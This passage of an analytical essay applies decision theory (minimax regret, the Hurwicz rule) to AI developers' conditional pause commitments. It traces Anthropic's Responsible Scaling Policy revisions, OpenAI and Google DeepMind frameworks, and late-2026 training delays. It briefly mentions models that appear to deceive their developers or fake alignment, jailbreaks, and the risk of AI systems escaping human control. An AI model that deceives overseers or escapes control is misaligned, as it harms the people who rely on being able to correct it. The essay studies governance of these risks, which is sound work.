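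It is reasonable to refuse a report that replaces a better one. The analogy with insurance is weaker, because insurance can change how carefully the owner behaves, and so the chance of damage, while ordering a report doesn't change the drug. In Hill's second case, accepting the report changes the investor's estimate of the chance of regular performance from exactly 1/3 to a range of 2/15 to 4/5. Hill argues that by choosing, she learns what she can expect to believe later, and that a consistent chooser's present beliefs must fit her expected ones. This explains why the theory needs the change, but it gives her no evidence for the new estimate.

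Hill's account does not justify the Hurwicz developer's decision to skip its safety test. The test would not have replaced any other information, and the developer refused it only because it expected to break its own plan.

### How people handle their own reversals

Experiments can test whether people foresee their reversals. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007; journal version 2009), Hey and Lotito had 50 students at the University of York each work through 12 decision trees with known probabilities. In one tree, the student could take a 25 per cent chance of £31, with £1 otherwise. Or they could enter a lottery that paid nothing 75 per cent of the time and otherwise let them choose between £30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £50.

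The choices have the same structure as those in Lotito's example of the woman with the ticket. A naive person with preferences like hers enters the lottery and takes the £30, a resolute one enters and gambles, and a sophisticated one takes the first option.

The students also bid in groups of five for the right to play each tree, with the highest bidder paying the second-highest bid. The bids help to detect foresight, because a naive student bids what a tree would be worth under a plan they will later abandon, while a sophisticated student bids what it is worth given what they will actually do.

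In such experiments, people asked the same question twice give different answers about 25 to 35 per cent of the time, so one choice is weak evidence of a person's type. Hey and Lotito therefore fitted a model of each type to each student's 24 choices and bids, and assigned the student to the type whose model fitted best. They classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated.

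These labels don't apply to expected utility maximisers, who have no reversals to foresee. Only 28 of the students clearly departed from expected utility, and of these 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated. Hey and Lotito had thought that being resolute would be difficult, and they suggest it was common because students had to spend 15 minutes on each set of four trees, which gave them time to work out a strategy and see that it was worth keeping to.

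Hey and Panaccione (2011), in *Dynamic decision making*, found different proportions when they asked people to divide a sum of money twice, with a random event in between. Most were resolute, a smaller group were sophisticated and few were naive.

Naive people were the largest group in one experiment and resolute people in the other. Some of the difference may come from the statistical models used to sort people, but how people handle a reversal probably also depends on the task and the time they have to think. If so, results from students in one laboratory don't show whether an organisation will foresee its own reversals.

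### Dropping the plan or ignoring the past

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, asked which principle people give up when they dislike unknown odds. Their 157 subjects in Rotterdam bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 200. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The even-numbered cards had exactly the same mix. Each subject chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even, and could win €10.

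Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even gives a known chance of winning. The unknown numbers of odd blue cards and even yellow cards always add up to 67, so exactly 67 of the 200 cards win. Betting on red both times wins with 66. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even and let the subjects choose again. Once a subject knows that the card is odd, a bet on blue has an unknown chance of winning and a bet on red has a 33 per cent chance. Someone who dislikes unknown chances and looks only at what can still happen will switch to red.

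Fifty-one subjects had shown a dislike of unknown odds in separate bets on a similar bag. Of these, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism. Twenty-two of the 51 had first chosen the pair of bets that removed the uncertainty. After the announcement, 17 of those 22 switched to red and 4 kept to their plan. Subjects who were neutral towards unknown odds mostly behaved like expected utility maximisers.

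Anyone who would switch to red whichever number came up has in effect bet on red throughout, with 66 winning cards instead of the plan's 67. The developer that paid for a pause and did not use it suffered a larger loss of the same kind.

Nineteen of the 51 satisfied both principles, but this may not be a counterexample to the theory, because 18 of them had bet on red from the start and so accepted slightly worse odds throughout. They may have thought working out the better combination was not worth an expected 5 cents. If those choices do not count as keeping to a plan, the proportion of the 51 who were dynamically consistent falls to 17.6 per cent. An earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort found 14.5 per cent, even though it asked subjects only to imagine receiving the information.

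Bleichrodt and colleagues paid each subject for one of four decisions, chosen at random, which may have hidden some subjects' dislike of unknown odds. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether this payment method lets subjects spread their bets across the whole experiment, so that they seem neutral to unknown odds when they are not. Their results suggest that about half of the subjects who disliked unknown odds treated the separate choices as a single problem. Bleichrodt and colleagues sealed each subject's paid decision in an envelope beforehand, but the subjects did not know which decision it was, so they could still have spread their bets.

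In *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko found that people can place a negative value on information when it would stop them from hedging against unknown odds, and that this was linked to their dislike of such odds. They also report that a wish to avoid complexity cannot explain the result. The finding fits the prediction that sophisticated choosers will sometimes refuse information.

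### What the experiments can settle

The experiments can show how often people foresee their reversals and whether they can keep to a plan they no longer prefer. The resolute students are evidence against the claim that nobody can keep to such a plan. But they had a few pounds at stake and no rival, and they acted on their plans in the same session. A developer might have to keep its plan for months, and perhaps after the people who made it have left.

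The card experiment cannot show whether the subjects who switched were naive. Nobody told them that they would choose a second time, so they could not foresee the switch or resolve against it. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with subjects who know about the second choice. They also warn that raising the stakes would increase the penalty for avoiding unknown odds, which would lead some people who dislike such odds to choose as if they did not.

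None of these studies tests minimax regret or the plain Hurwicz rule. The Hurwicz rule cannot produce the pattern in the card experiment, because it is indifferent between the bets there, as it is between Ellsberg's bets.

Counting the people of each type also cannot show whether people ought to keep their plans, because those who accept the same data can disagree about which principle the switchers should have followed. A critic can take the 17 switchers as proof that a dislike of unknown odds leads to foolish choices. A defender of resolve can say that they should have kept their first bet, and a defender of foresight can say that they would have chosen differently if someone had warned them.

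## Conditional pause commitments that AI developers made and revised

In the pause example, the alarm either sounds or does not, and nobody can change the plan between the test and the choice. AI companies can revise the policy documents that contain their promises to pause, and the triggers can be hard to recognise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the fullest record of such revisions. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026.

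### If-then commitments and their escape clauses

Holden Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper that gave the general form of these commitments. In 2023 he worked on the idea of a responsible scaling policy with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the company's own policy.

In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could contain an escape clause so that careless companies would not overtake those that paused. The clause would let a company stop following its commitments if someone who did not follow them was close to building more capable models. METR proposed that a company using such a clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe, and that it should be accountable for continuing to scale.

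An escape clause adds a branch to the plan. The developer announces in advance that after an alarm it will pause if no careless rival is close and scale if one is. The duties METR proposes discourage developers from taking the second branch, because a company would have to call its own product dangerous.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, now thinks that METR's wording overestimated how well tests would reveal danger, and perhaps how willing governments would be to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe. As an example, he says that Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that one of its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position cannot honestly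 announce an immediate danger or rule one out.

### What Anthropic promised from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to introduce the stricter set. It had also committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so if the safeguards were late, it had to pause training or deployment until they were ready. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what models at those levels would require.

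The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A footnote in version 2.0, of October 2024, broadened the exception to cover any rival developer and risks that were not imminent. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the ground that it would be adding little to the total danger. It would then also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

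Another provision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from this period let the company avoid a pause if temporary measures were good enough. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels.

Version 2.0 also changed the response to a model that could replicate itself and act autonomously at a specified level. The first version required higher safety standards for such a model, but version 2.0 required only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had come to believe that these abilities did not call for ASL-3. The new version also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, and that the most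 accurate tests change often.

Anthropic (2026) also admits, in its online log of changes to the policy, that it fell short of the first version in small ways. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and its tests omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's reason, that teams needed time to test properly, is plausible, but this is still an early case of a company missing a requirement and then relaxing it.

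The policy also led Anthropic to do a lot of difficult work. ASL-3 required strong protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic had to build classifiers that block dangerous requests, run them in production, handle complaints about false alarms and decide which customers to exempt. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same robustness without a very similar policy, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort, and he calls the policy's effect on information security mixed.

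### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. On February 24, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic also dropped its general promise to delay development until its safeguards were adequate.

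Anthropic's main reason for the change, given in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. The policy argues that if one developer pauses while others train and deploy systems without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the pause example, this would make pausing less valuable when the danger is real, because rivals would create the danger that the developer had avoided.

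Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but said it wanted to prepare for it. The argument alone does not explain why the company had to rewrite the policy in advance, because the escape clause in version 2 already covered much the same situation. Karnofsky wrote that waiting until Anthropic had to invoke the clause would not obviously have been wrong, but he leaned against it and considered the change urgent.

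Karnofsky's other reasons explain the urgency better. People at Anthropic understood the higher levels to require protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft by state-backed programmes. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection by then except by pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. According to a report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites, the highest level of security for model weights is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

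According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the pause commitment also gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that its models had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. This could have given a misleading picture of the risk. GovAI notes that Anthropic promises to "strive to advance" the industry-wide recommendations without committing itself to them.

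The Hurwicz developer that skipped its safety test also had a reason to avoid learning the result, though it wanted to avoid scaling rather than pausing. An ambiguous test makes this easier, because the developer can run the test and interpret the result favourably.

Karnofsky does not want any company to promise a pause, for reasons that go beyond Anthropic's position in 2026. He thinks a company should commit only to actions that it can specify precisely and that would be good in almost any circumstances, and he has very little confidence that anyone can do this for a unilateral pause. Whether a pause would help depends on current politics and on what evidence the company could show. In the climate of early 2026, he expected that a company that stopped to raise the alarm would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argued that the leader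 of a race is usually the most credible party to offer a draw. He could still imagine circumstances that would justify a pause.

### The objection that a promise one can rewrite is no commitment

Several people who commented on Karnofsky's post had understood the old policy differently. One reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The same commenter thought the 2023 text clearly described a policy that Anthropic would improve as it learned more, not one that it would follow only if other companies did the same.

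Another argued that a company has not committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the commitment at any time. On this view, a pause would really depend on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea when the time came. A defender of the original policy answered that the policy had stated very clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that whether it might later change was a separate matter.

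Karnofsky accepted that the first policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, but he wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the project. He had hoped the policies would push companies to improve their safeguards, give regulators practices to copy and build agreement about the risks, none of which needed an ironclad promise. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He was also surprised that people gave so few specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it.

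A revisable promise can still affect what a company does, so the objection goes too far if it means otherwise. Anthropic built its jailbreak defences partly because falling short of a public standard would have been embarrassing. But embarrassment, like the small penalty in the pause example, constrains a company only up to a point. Anthropic kept its promise when doing so was manageable, but rewrote it when keeping it might have meant years of delay, which was when outsiders most needed the promise to hold.

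Karnofsky partly concedes this in his reply to the worry about bad signals. He thinks companies were never planning to take such drastic measures alone, whatever their policies said, and that regulators are better off knowing this. That is a good reason to correct the text, but it also means that readers who took the earlier text at its word were misled, intentionally or not.

Another objection is legal. One commenter pointed out that California and New York now require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them, and that the European Union's code of practice allows companies to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. A company that removes a commitment from its framework therefore also reduces what such laws require of it.

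*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine the triggers for a pause that people would have written in 2020, such as a model that seems to deceive its developers or fake agreement with their aims. Models have since done these things or nearly done them, and the essay concludes that companies should pause, as the imagined commitments would have required. This approach avoids the problem of companies moving a trigger as they get near it. But nobody made those commitments, and a sceptic can reply that people in 2020 would have chosen different triggers had they known what today's models are like.

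### The version in force

Version 3.4, the latest version of Anthropic's policy, took effect on July 8, 2026. It keeps part of the pause commitment, conditional on what competitors are doing. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
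| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does | Depends on Anthropic's best effort to assess their safeguards |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No delay required |

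The policy therefore requires a delay when Anthropic is well ahead or when all its relevant rivals are careful, but not when several companies are close together and some are careless, which is the situation people fear most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom be well ahead. Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of intentions and thinks both their benefits and their drawbacks are small. It is very hard for a company to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are.

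Anthropic can choose to pause in other situations, which it clarified in version 3.1 after readers questioned whether version 3.0 allowed this. It can also rewrite the policy again. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give earlier notice.

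Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain. In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

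In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

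On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. Zinner explains that a trigger based on forecasts can give an earlier warning, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the company has not published enough of the evidence behind it.

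Under version 3.4, this finding commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that it will search for threats, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and published reports with outside review. It need not delay anything unless one of the situations in the table applies. Version 2 had a similar threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic's staff associated that threshold with safeguards that Karnofsky thought the company could meet in time only by something close to a pause. The definitions differ, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have declared under the old rules. Still, within nine months of dropping the general pause commitment, Anthropic reported reaching the kind of threshold that had made the commitment so burdensome.

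### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. The two companies chose different ways out.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with a "High" capability, and during development as well for one with a "Critical" capability. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level, and it promised to halt further development of any model with a Critical capability until it did.

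OpenAI's escape clause applies if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its requirements, but only after it has confirmed that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment and judged that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can see a rival's release, whereas unreleased progress by a rival would have been enough to trigger the escape clause in Anthropic's version 2.

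Google DeepMind made a weaker promise in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do little for society unless all the relevant companies adopted them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This condition applies from the start, so Google DeepMind would not need to invoke an exception if it held back because others had not adopted the safeguards. With its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic moved from a position like OpenAI's to one much closer to Google DeepMind's.

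### The delays of late 2026

While the written commitments were getting weaker, companies began to hold models back without a published rule that required it in advance. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it failed to meet company standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Of all the steps that year, this comes closest to the if-then form, since the release depended on test results, but it did not stop the development of later models.

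That month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve model capabilities more slowly. Anthropic did not at first seem likely to do this alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October filing for the stock market listing to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators but leave the rest until the whole industry acted. In November, the day before the shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety released a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement has more than 1,000 signatories.

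On November 30, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company would postpone the work further if necessary.

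As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up.

Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay would set Anthropic back much. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be very risky after a public statement by the chief executive, because someone inside the company would probably expose it. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement what Anthropic would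 otherwise have done.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay stops one training run while research on better methods continues. The 14-day wait could do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, because every new model would start contributing to research later. This would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

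Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are so close together. He and the forecasters can both be right, since he is measuring how much of its lead a company gives up and they are measuring how much time the world gains. If both are roughly correct, a company that pauses alone loses much of its lead while the world gains little time, which supports Anthropic's argument for industry-wide rules. It also suggests that short waits before using each new model may add up to more time than one conspicuous stop.

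None of these steps restores the old commitment. Anthropic chose the higher standard and the delay together and announced them afterwards, so outsiders could not have known in advance what would make it stop, and dropping the 14-day wait later would break no promise beyond the experiment itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to formalise the steps over time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January.

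In the same essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the broadest promise to stop that Anthropic's leadership has made since version 3.0, and it has no exception for competitors. But unlike an if-then commitment, it has no trigger, such as a test result, capability or date that would show the belief to be false, and it does not specify whose belief counts.

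Amodei's condition also depends on whether safe AI is possible at all. A developer whose tests had just raised concerns about one model could still believe that a later one would be safe, and so continue without breaking its word. The commitments of 2023 were meant to stop a developer that was not ready, even if it still believed safe AI was possible.

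## Telling an inconsistent revision from a justified one

Amodei's promise to stop is so loose that Anthropic could hardly break it. The pause commitment of 2023 was definite enough to break, and Anthropic dropped it, but dropping a plan is not inconsistent in itself. A developer can abandon a plan to pause for at least five reasons:

- The plan allowed for it. The developer said it would pause unless a careless rival was close behind, and one is.
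- The developer learned something the plan had left out, such as a fault in the test that raised the alarm.
- Rivals behaved differently from what the developer expected, so a pause now costs more or prevents less harm.
- The developer's aims changed, or new leaders with different aims took over.
- Everything that happened was on the developer's original list of possibilities, and its aims are the same, but the rule that picked the pause now ranks scaling above it.

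Only the last case is a reversal, the inconsistency that minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule can produce. A developer can still deserve blame in the other cases. For example, new leaders who drop their predecessors' promise let down anyone who relied on it, even though they aren't contradicting a plan of their own. A developer can also reverse a plan without breaking a promise, if it kept the plan private.

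An escape clause excuses a revision only if the clause described the circumstances in advance. If the plan lets the board change anything at any time, no revision could count as inconsistent. Most developers know that rivals may speed up, and a developer that had allowed for this cannot justify a revision by calling it a surprise.

### Applying the pause example

A developer can check a decision to drop a pause by applying its rule, with what it knows now, to all the options it had at the start. If the rule would still pick the pause, dropping it is an inconsistent revision.

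In the pause example, pausing after an alarm loses 7. Suppose rivals' progress raises that loss to 13. A developer using minimax regret plans a pause only if the loss is below 12, so it would not have planned to pause at 13 and can scale without contradicting itself. If the loss rises only to 10, the developer would still have planned the pause, so dropping it is a reversal. The developer can truthfully say that its rivals raised the loss from pausing, but that is not why it dropped the plan, because under the same rule it would have dropped the plan at 7.

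If the loss is below 6, minimax regret favours pausing even after the alarm, so a developer that scales is not following the rule. Under the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5, the lower limit is also 6, but the upper limit is 16.

Rivals can also make a pause less useful without increasing what the developer gives up by pausing. Suppose a careless rival will cause some of the harm whatever the developer does. If the danger is real, the payoffs from stopping at the start and from pausing after an alarm then both fall by $r$, while the payoff from scaling stays at −16. The planned pause still has a largest regret of 11, from a false alarm, but the largest regret of always scaling falls from 16 to $16-r$. Minimax regret selects the planned pause only if $r$ is below 5, and the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5 selects it only if $r$ is below 9. After an alarm, both rules favour scaling whatever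 $r$ is. A developer that drops its pause and blames careless rivals is therefore reversing if $r$ is 3, but not if $r$ is 10.

### The change of February 2026

No published account shows Anthropic following a fixed decision rule, so the pause example is useful only for sorting the reasons the company gave for dropping its general promise to pause.

Anthropic did not use its escape clause, and by its own account the situation the clause covered had not yet arisen. According to GovAI, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause if its safeguards were late, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and then invoke the clause, but this would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the total risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which GovAI thinks was the best option.

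GovAI also points out that the clause had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were lax. It now starts from looser safeguards and tightens them if its rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches lead to much the same action when the company knows what its rivals are doing, but only the old one keeps the strict safeguards when it doesn't know.

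The grounds that look most like new information are that tests could leave the danger unclear for months, and that adequate security might have required years of delay. But the Carnegie Endowment had warned in 2024 that tests can mislead, and when Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, it did not know what its higher levels would require, so it could not know how long a pause might last. A defender can say that the company has since learned what those levels require, while a critic can say that anyone who makes an open-ended promise should allow for a long pause.

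Anthropic justified its revision mainly by its rivals' behaviour, the ground that is hardest to count as a surprise. METR's original proposal and the first version of Anthropic's policy both covered the case of reckless rivals. By GovAI's count, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, but regulation strict enough to hold everyone back did not appear. Karnofsky had hoped for such regulation, but by the time of the revision he did not regard its absence as news.

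The public record contains no clear sign that Anthropic's aims changed. One commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed to the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make from a stock market listing, but a motive does not show that the company's aims changed. There may also have been no plan to begin with, as Karnofsky suggests, and GovAI had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If there was no plan, the company withdrew a text that readers had taken for one.

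A reversal would show up as a consideration that the company had known about from the start gaining weight as the time to act on the promise approached. The worry about careless rivals fits this pattern. No alarm had sounded, but a developer following minimax regret would give up the planned pause without one, as soon as it could no longer choose never to build. However, an expected utility maximiser that had come to think a pause would be worse than it first estimated could have published the same announcement. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know which options Anthropic compared in 2023, and how bad it thought a pause would be then and in 2026, none of which is public.

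### Whether minimax regret forbids pausing

The 2026 LessWrong essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a chooser who uses minimax regret should never plan a pause, however dangerous the technology. If so, dropping a pause could never reverse a plan made under that rule.

The essay is about countries that have agreed to a worldwide pause and could secretly break it. The winner of a secret race would have sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The essay treats this prize as enormous but finite. A country caught cheating would suffer a finite penalty, such as sanctions or military strikes. If everyone complies, the status quo continues. Since nobody can know how likely a rival is to cheat or succeed, the essay compares the largest regret each choice could lead to. Its payoffs are symbols, so the numbers below are invented.

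| Situation | Payoff from racing | Payoff from pausing | Regret of racing | Regret of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is racing secretly and will win unless this country races too | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The rival is pausing, and inspectors would catch a secret race | −50 | 10 | 60 | 0 |

The largest regret is 1,000 for pausing and 60 for racing, so the rule picks racing. It does so whenever the prize is worth more than the status quo and the penalty combined.

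The essay also calls pausing "robustly dominated", which is too strong, because pausing has a payoff 60 higher than racing if the rival is also pausing. An expected utility maximiser would pause if the chance of the first situation were below about 5.7 per cent.

The comparison has only one stage. The country chooses between racing and pausing, and neither option responds to what it later learns. Suppose it can also pause, watch its rival and start racing if it catches the rival cheating. Say this plan yields 960 in the first situation, because of the late start, and 8 in the second, because of the cost of watching. Its regrets are 40 and 2, so it is now the minimax regret choice.

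This plan is also stable, unlike the plan in the pause example. By watching, the country learns which situation it is in, so no uncertainty remains that could be evaluated differently under the rule at the second stage. The country races if it has caught its rival and otherwise keeps pausing.

But if a rival might cheat without being caught, the watchful plan has a regret of 1,000 in that case, and the rule selects racing again, however unlikely the case is. The essay argues that no monitoring can reliably catch a cheat in time, because a research program can look like ordinary work until it crosses the decisive threshold. If that is true, its conclusion holds against the watchful plan. But the essay's regret argument grants that compliance is verifiable and concludes that pausing loses even then. If compliance is verifiable, the watchful plan is available and can win.

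The verdict also changes if the winner of the race may lose control of what it builds. A commenter on the essay objects that the AI systems might be the only winners, in which case the country that cheats loses too and has no reason to cheat. Adding a situation in which the rival pauses and the country races undetected but loses control of its system, with a payoff of −2,000, gives racing a regret of 2,010, against 1,000 for pausing, so the rule picks pausing. With the other payoffs as in the table, the rule picks pausing whenever the payoff from losing control is below −990. If the rival races and loses control, everyone may suffer equally whichever choice the country makes, in which case neither choice causes any regret.

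The commenter adds that the risk of losing control can fall as people learn how to manage it, so a pause improves the odds that anyone wins. This would make pausing worth more than the status quo. If waiting preserved so much of the prize that pausing paid more than 950 when the rival also paused, minimax regret would favour pausing even with no risk of losing control.

The author accepts in reply that the prize may be "a lottery rather than a clear reward", but argues that this makes the problem harder. Nobody could tell whether a rival was using its computers for safety research or for cheating, and limits on computing power might fail because the threshold is a level of capability. Evidence gathered during a pause might look equally like progress and failure. The author also fears that the countries most willing to cheat would be the most reckless.

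These are serious objections to a worldwide pause, but they don't fix the regret calculation. A lottery has a single value only if someone supplies its odds, and the essay denies that anyone can. Without odds, the good and bad outcomes of winning have to stay separate in the table, and the bad one can make racing the choice with the larger regret. The reply also leaves open the main disagreement, whether anyone can measure progress in making AI safe. Whether minimax regret rules out pausing therefore depends on which plans and outcomes are in the table, which is a reason to write them down.

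### What to write into a commitment

A developer that intends to keep to its plan has the strongest reason to record the options and payoffs it considered, because it will later have to judge the plan as it looked at the start. The record would include options that later disappear, such as never building the system. It would also include the date, since a plan made a year earlier might rank the options differently. The repair that keeps lost options on the menu needs the same record. In the pause example, a minimax regret developer could state its exit condition in one sentence: it will pause after an alarm unless pausing loses more than 12. Outsiders could then tell that a loss of 10 does not justify abandoning the plan.

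Critics of both rules would state probabilities instead. In the pause example, an expected utility maximiser pauses if the probability of real danger after an alarm is above $(x+4)/20$, where $x$ is the loss from pausing. The threshold is 0.55 for a loss of 7 and 0.70 for a loss of 10. A developer that published this formula would disclose both its trigger and its exit condition, though outsiders would still have to trust its estimates.

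Some of the rebuilt rules require other entries. Fargier and Guillaume's cautious rule needs a limit on acceptable losses, and Lim and Park's criteria require the developer to decide in advance how it will interpret each possible result, including an unclear one. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy did something similar by counting doubt against the model.

Those who favour foresight advise promising only what one will actually do. GovAI comes close to this when it concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. Foresight also means anticipating rivals' moves, and an escape clause seems the natural way to allow for them. But neither minimax regret nor the Hurwicz rule gives the developer any reason to prefer a plan with such a clause to having no plan to pause.

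Suppose that when an alarm sounds, the developer in the pause example will learn whether its rivals have advanced. Pausing loses 7 if they have not and 13 if they have.

| Plan | Largest regret | Hurwicz score, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 20 | 0 |
| Build and always scale | 16 | 2 |
| Build and pause on any alarm | 17 | 3.5 |
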